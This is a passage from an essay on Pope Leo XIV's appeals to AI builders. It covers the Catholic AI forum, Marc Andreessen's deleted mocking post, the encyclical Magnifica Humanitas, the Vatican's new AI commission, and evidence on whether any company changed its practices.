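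Young Catholic entrepreneurs pitched their products to investors on the sidelines of the forum. In the media workshop, Eike Petersen of Aid to the Church in Need, a charity for persecuted Christians, hoped AI could bring the charity's stories to more people.

### A mocking reply

Leo's message reached a larger and less friendly audience when his X account posted part of it on 7 November. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reposted it with a picture of a magazine journalist looking sceptical during an interview with the actress Sydney Sweeney. He later deleted the post, but a Gizmodo editor had already seen it, according to the site's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* (2025). Louisa Clarence-Smith, US business editor of The Times, also described the episode. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against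 the power of large technology companies, accused Andreessen and other industry leaders of treating any request as "a cardinal sin".

Clarence-Smith, in *The first American pope has emerged as one of the most lucid*, recalled that Andreessen had written elsewhere that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", so Andreessen may have taken moral discernment to be a polite name for delay. Leo hadn't asked anyone to slow down, but discernment takes time, and a company that practises it honestly will sometimes decide not to release something. Andreessen could fairly have objected that delay can also harm people, such as patients waiting for a better drug. The pope's defenders could have answered that this is a reason to weigh the harms on both sides, which is roughly what discernment means.

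Reactions varied among both investors and the public. Gizmodo found perhaps more people defending Andreessen than attacking him, including a partner at Sequoia Capital, another large venture firm. Some critics were Christians offended on the pope's behalf, and others disliked the companies Andreessen funds.

### Objections to the appeal and to the forum

Andreessen's post shows how little the appeal binds anyone. An investor who finds it silly can ignore it and face only a few days of criticism online. Leo's defenders can reply that even a general principle may help an engineer who already has doubts about a feature and wants support for raising them in a meeting. That seems right, but only if the engineer has doubts and the company listens. A company that listens may also lose the business to a rival with fewer scruples.

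The forum's sponsorship is also a problem, because Longbeard both organises the forum and sells Catholic AI. The Pontifical Gregorian University's *Building Catholic AI* (2025) lists the 2025 meeting as a private event. Since the forum exists to support new products, its participants are unlikely to conclude that the Church needs fewer of them.

Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, reported that Sanders saw three main problems with AI for the Church: the false affection of AI models, dependence on systems with a built-in worldview, and forgery. The case of Garcia's son shows how serious the first can be. Forgery could include a fake recording of a bishop announcing a change in teaching. Crux, the Catholic news site that published the interview, disclosed in the article that Longbeard has sponsored it for many years.

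Sanders spoke most about built-in worldviews. "Whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say," he told Crux, and he thought the Church shouldn't run its teaching on systems it doesn't control. The argument is sound up to a point, and it is also a sales argument for a Catholic supplier. But the Church doesn't own Longbeard either. If a diocese moved from a general chatbot to Magisterium AI, it would get a supplier that shares its faith and links to Church documents, but a private company would still control the system's answers.

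Sanders wants the Vatican to help create a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for how faithfully AI models represent Church teaching. This is a better remedy than the sponsorship objection would suggest. Longbeard presumably hopes to do well on the benchmark, but independent testers could find Magisterium AI worse than a rival, and any diocese could then see the result. The organisers have also given critics a platform, since Max Tegmark called for a pause at the first forum and Garcia spoke at the second. The conflict of interest is real, but so far the company has let people speak who make its business harder.

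Another worry is that chatbots will replace parish life. Sanders himself raised this in 2025, when he asked how to "off-ramp" people from Magisterium AI into a community where they could see the faith lived. According to Rome Reports, John Cannon founded an app, Monk Mindset, that eventually connects users with a local religious community. Another participant, Father John Darazio, warned that some people could become dependent on AI tools.

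Against this, Sanders argues that a ban would only push people towards personal AI accounts that nobody in the Church can see or shape. Bishop Stephen Wang, whose diocese is in southern England, similarly said in 2026 that many people now begin looking for faith online or through AI. Both are probably right about where people start. It is less clear where they end up, because an app company usually does better when its users stay in the app. Reed reported that, according to internal statistics from Magisterium AI and Hallow, a Catholic prayer app, their AI tools have helped to bring people into the Church. Those are the companies' own figures, and some of these people might have joined anyway. A count of users who were still attending a parish a year later would be more convincing.

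### The encyclical

Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII responded to the Industrial Revolution. Tech Brew's *Thou shalt not scale* gives the new document's length as 42,300 words, about 120 times the length of Leo's message to the forum. In the document, Leo warned that a tiny elite was building AI with little oversight and a winner-takes-all attitude.

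He asked developers to work for the common good rather than profit, and he called for robust regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). The two requests depend on each other. Suppose a company drops a flirtatious companion character because teenagers are growing attached to it. If its competitors keep theirs, the teenagers may switch to those, and the company will have lost money without protecting anyone. A rule that applied to every company would remove this disadvantage.

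When he presented the encyclical on 25 May, Leo XIV (2026) said that AI "needs to be disarmed". He admitted that the word was strong and compared the task with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament. He had heard accounts of weapons that act almost beyond human control, and of algorithms that use prejudiced data to block people from health care and jobs. So "disarmed" seems to apply to more than weapons. For someone who builds hiring software, it would presumably mean preventing the program from rejecting applicants unfairly.

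The encyclical also repeats the point in *Antiqua et nova* that a person's worth doesn't depend on ability or output. Leo called the opposite view particularly insidious. At a July panel, the bioethicist Michael Baggot connected paragraph 117, on the pressure to optimise, with companies that use AI to screen embryos for traits such as height or intelligence. The moderator said that Baggot sits on Magisterium AI's scholarly advisory board (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar*, 2026). His example is useful to developers because it concerns an actual product, which a Catholic engineer would probably have to refuse to build.

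Technology companies had spent months meeting Vatican officials in the hope of influencing the text, Tech Brew reported, and its reception in Silicon Valley was mixed. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, appeared with the pope at the launch and welcomed the criticism. He said there was a real possibility that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale. "We need moral voices that the incentives cannot bend," he said (Fortune, 2026). This is a remarkable statement from an AI company's co-founder because it implies that incentives can bend people inside such companies, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to following the advice of those moral voices.

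In July, Nobel laureates and others met in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo and signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The organisers presented the meeting as an outgrowth of the encyclical, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026).

### A commission, and a call for institutions

In the same month as the encyclical, Leo approved an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence. It brings together four dicasteries, or Vatican departments (doctrine, human development, culture and education, and communication), and the pontifical academies for life, sciences and social sciences. Shiner describes its job as helping these bodies share information and drafting policy on the use of AI. The commission has no authority over technology companies, but a policy on which AI tools Vatican offices may use would give suppliers a specific standard to meet.

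Leo went further on 30 October 2026, when he spoke to AI researchers at a meeting in the Vatican. The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, sponsored the meeting. Leo said that the ethical principles were already known and that the "most urgent" task was to identify international institutions that could put them into practice. The Associated Press reported that he wanted "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability" so that people could examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. He also said that machines are tools, not persons, and should not be given legal status or allowed to make life-or-death decisions.

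This is a considerable change of emphasis from the forum message, which left everything to the builder's conscience. Leo also largely concedes the objection about vagueness, since more principles won't help much if companies don't follow the ones already known. But he didn't say which institution should do the work, and governments that are competing over AI may not want to give an international body the power to inspect their companies. The Vatican can host discussions about this but can't force an agreement.

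### The 2026 forum

The forum met at the Gregorian again a week later, on 5 and 6 November, with the encyclical as its theme. Vincent Higgins, now the forum's chief executive, listed four areas of work: evangelization, health care, education, and building AI responsibly with safeguards online. Many of the entrepreneurs wanted to train their own models. Sanders argued that companies now design AI to align with a billion people, "an impossible task". A Catholic model would face the same difficulty, because the Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members who disagree about many things, but it would at least have an official body of teaching to follow.

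Cardinal Michael Czerny, who presides over the new Vatican commission, opened the meeting by complaining that everyone feels the effects of AI "but nobody's listening" to one another, in the English wording of EWTN News' *‘We are all impacted by AI but nobody’s listening’ to one another* (2026). He wanted learning to be a shared dialogue instead of an isolated transaction. Two weeks later he discussed the encyclical's contrast between the tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem before an audience of AI experts. Both were collective efforts, he said, so people have to look at how the builders worked and what resulted, as Vatican News' *Cardenal Czerny* (2026) reported.

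Garcia returned and asked who is responsible when AI harms a child. She wanted outside testers to examine chatbots before release and a guarantee that companies could not disclose, keep or sell children's data. She told EWTN News that any policy to protect children must also hold someone accountable. Reed reported no answer from the companies present. Garcia's demands are much easier to check than anything in the 2025 papal message, since it is possible to establish, for example, whether an outside tester examined a chatbot before its release.

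### Has any company changed what it does?

There is little evidence that the appeal has changed what AI companies do. Microsoft and Palantir sent people to the 2025 forum, and an Anthropic co-founder praised the encyclical, but attendance and praise don't show that a company changed anything. Clarence-Smith wrote in early 2026, before the encyclical, that the Vatican's warnings had not yet affected what American technology leaders did, and nothing reported since contradicts her. The only investor documented to have backed down is Andreessen, who deleted his post after a public backlash.

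The Catholic products aren't evidence that the appeal had an effect either. Sanders was demonstrating Magisterium AI in April 2024, more than a year before Leo became pope, and Cannon had founded Monk Mindset before he came to the 2025 forum. The makers agree with much of the appeal, which is presumably why they attended.

A company may have changed something privately, and six months is a short time for an encyclical to affect products that take longer to plan. Even a public change would be hard to attribute to the appeal. If a large chatbot company adopted Garcia's outside testing, it would probably be responding to parents, courts and regulators as well as the pope. The most direct evidence would be a company document that cites his appeal as a reason for withdrawing a product or changing how it releases one.
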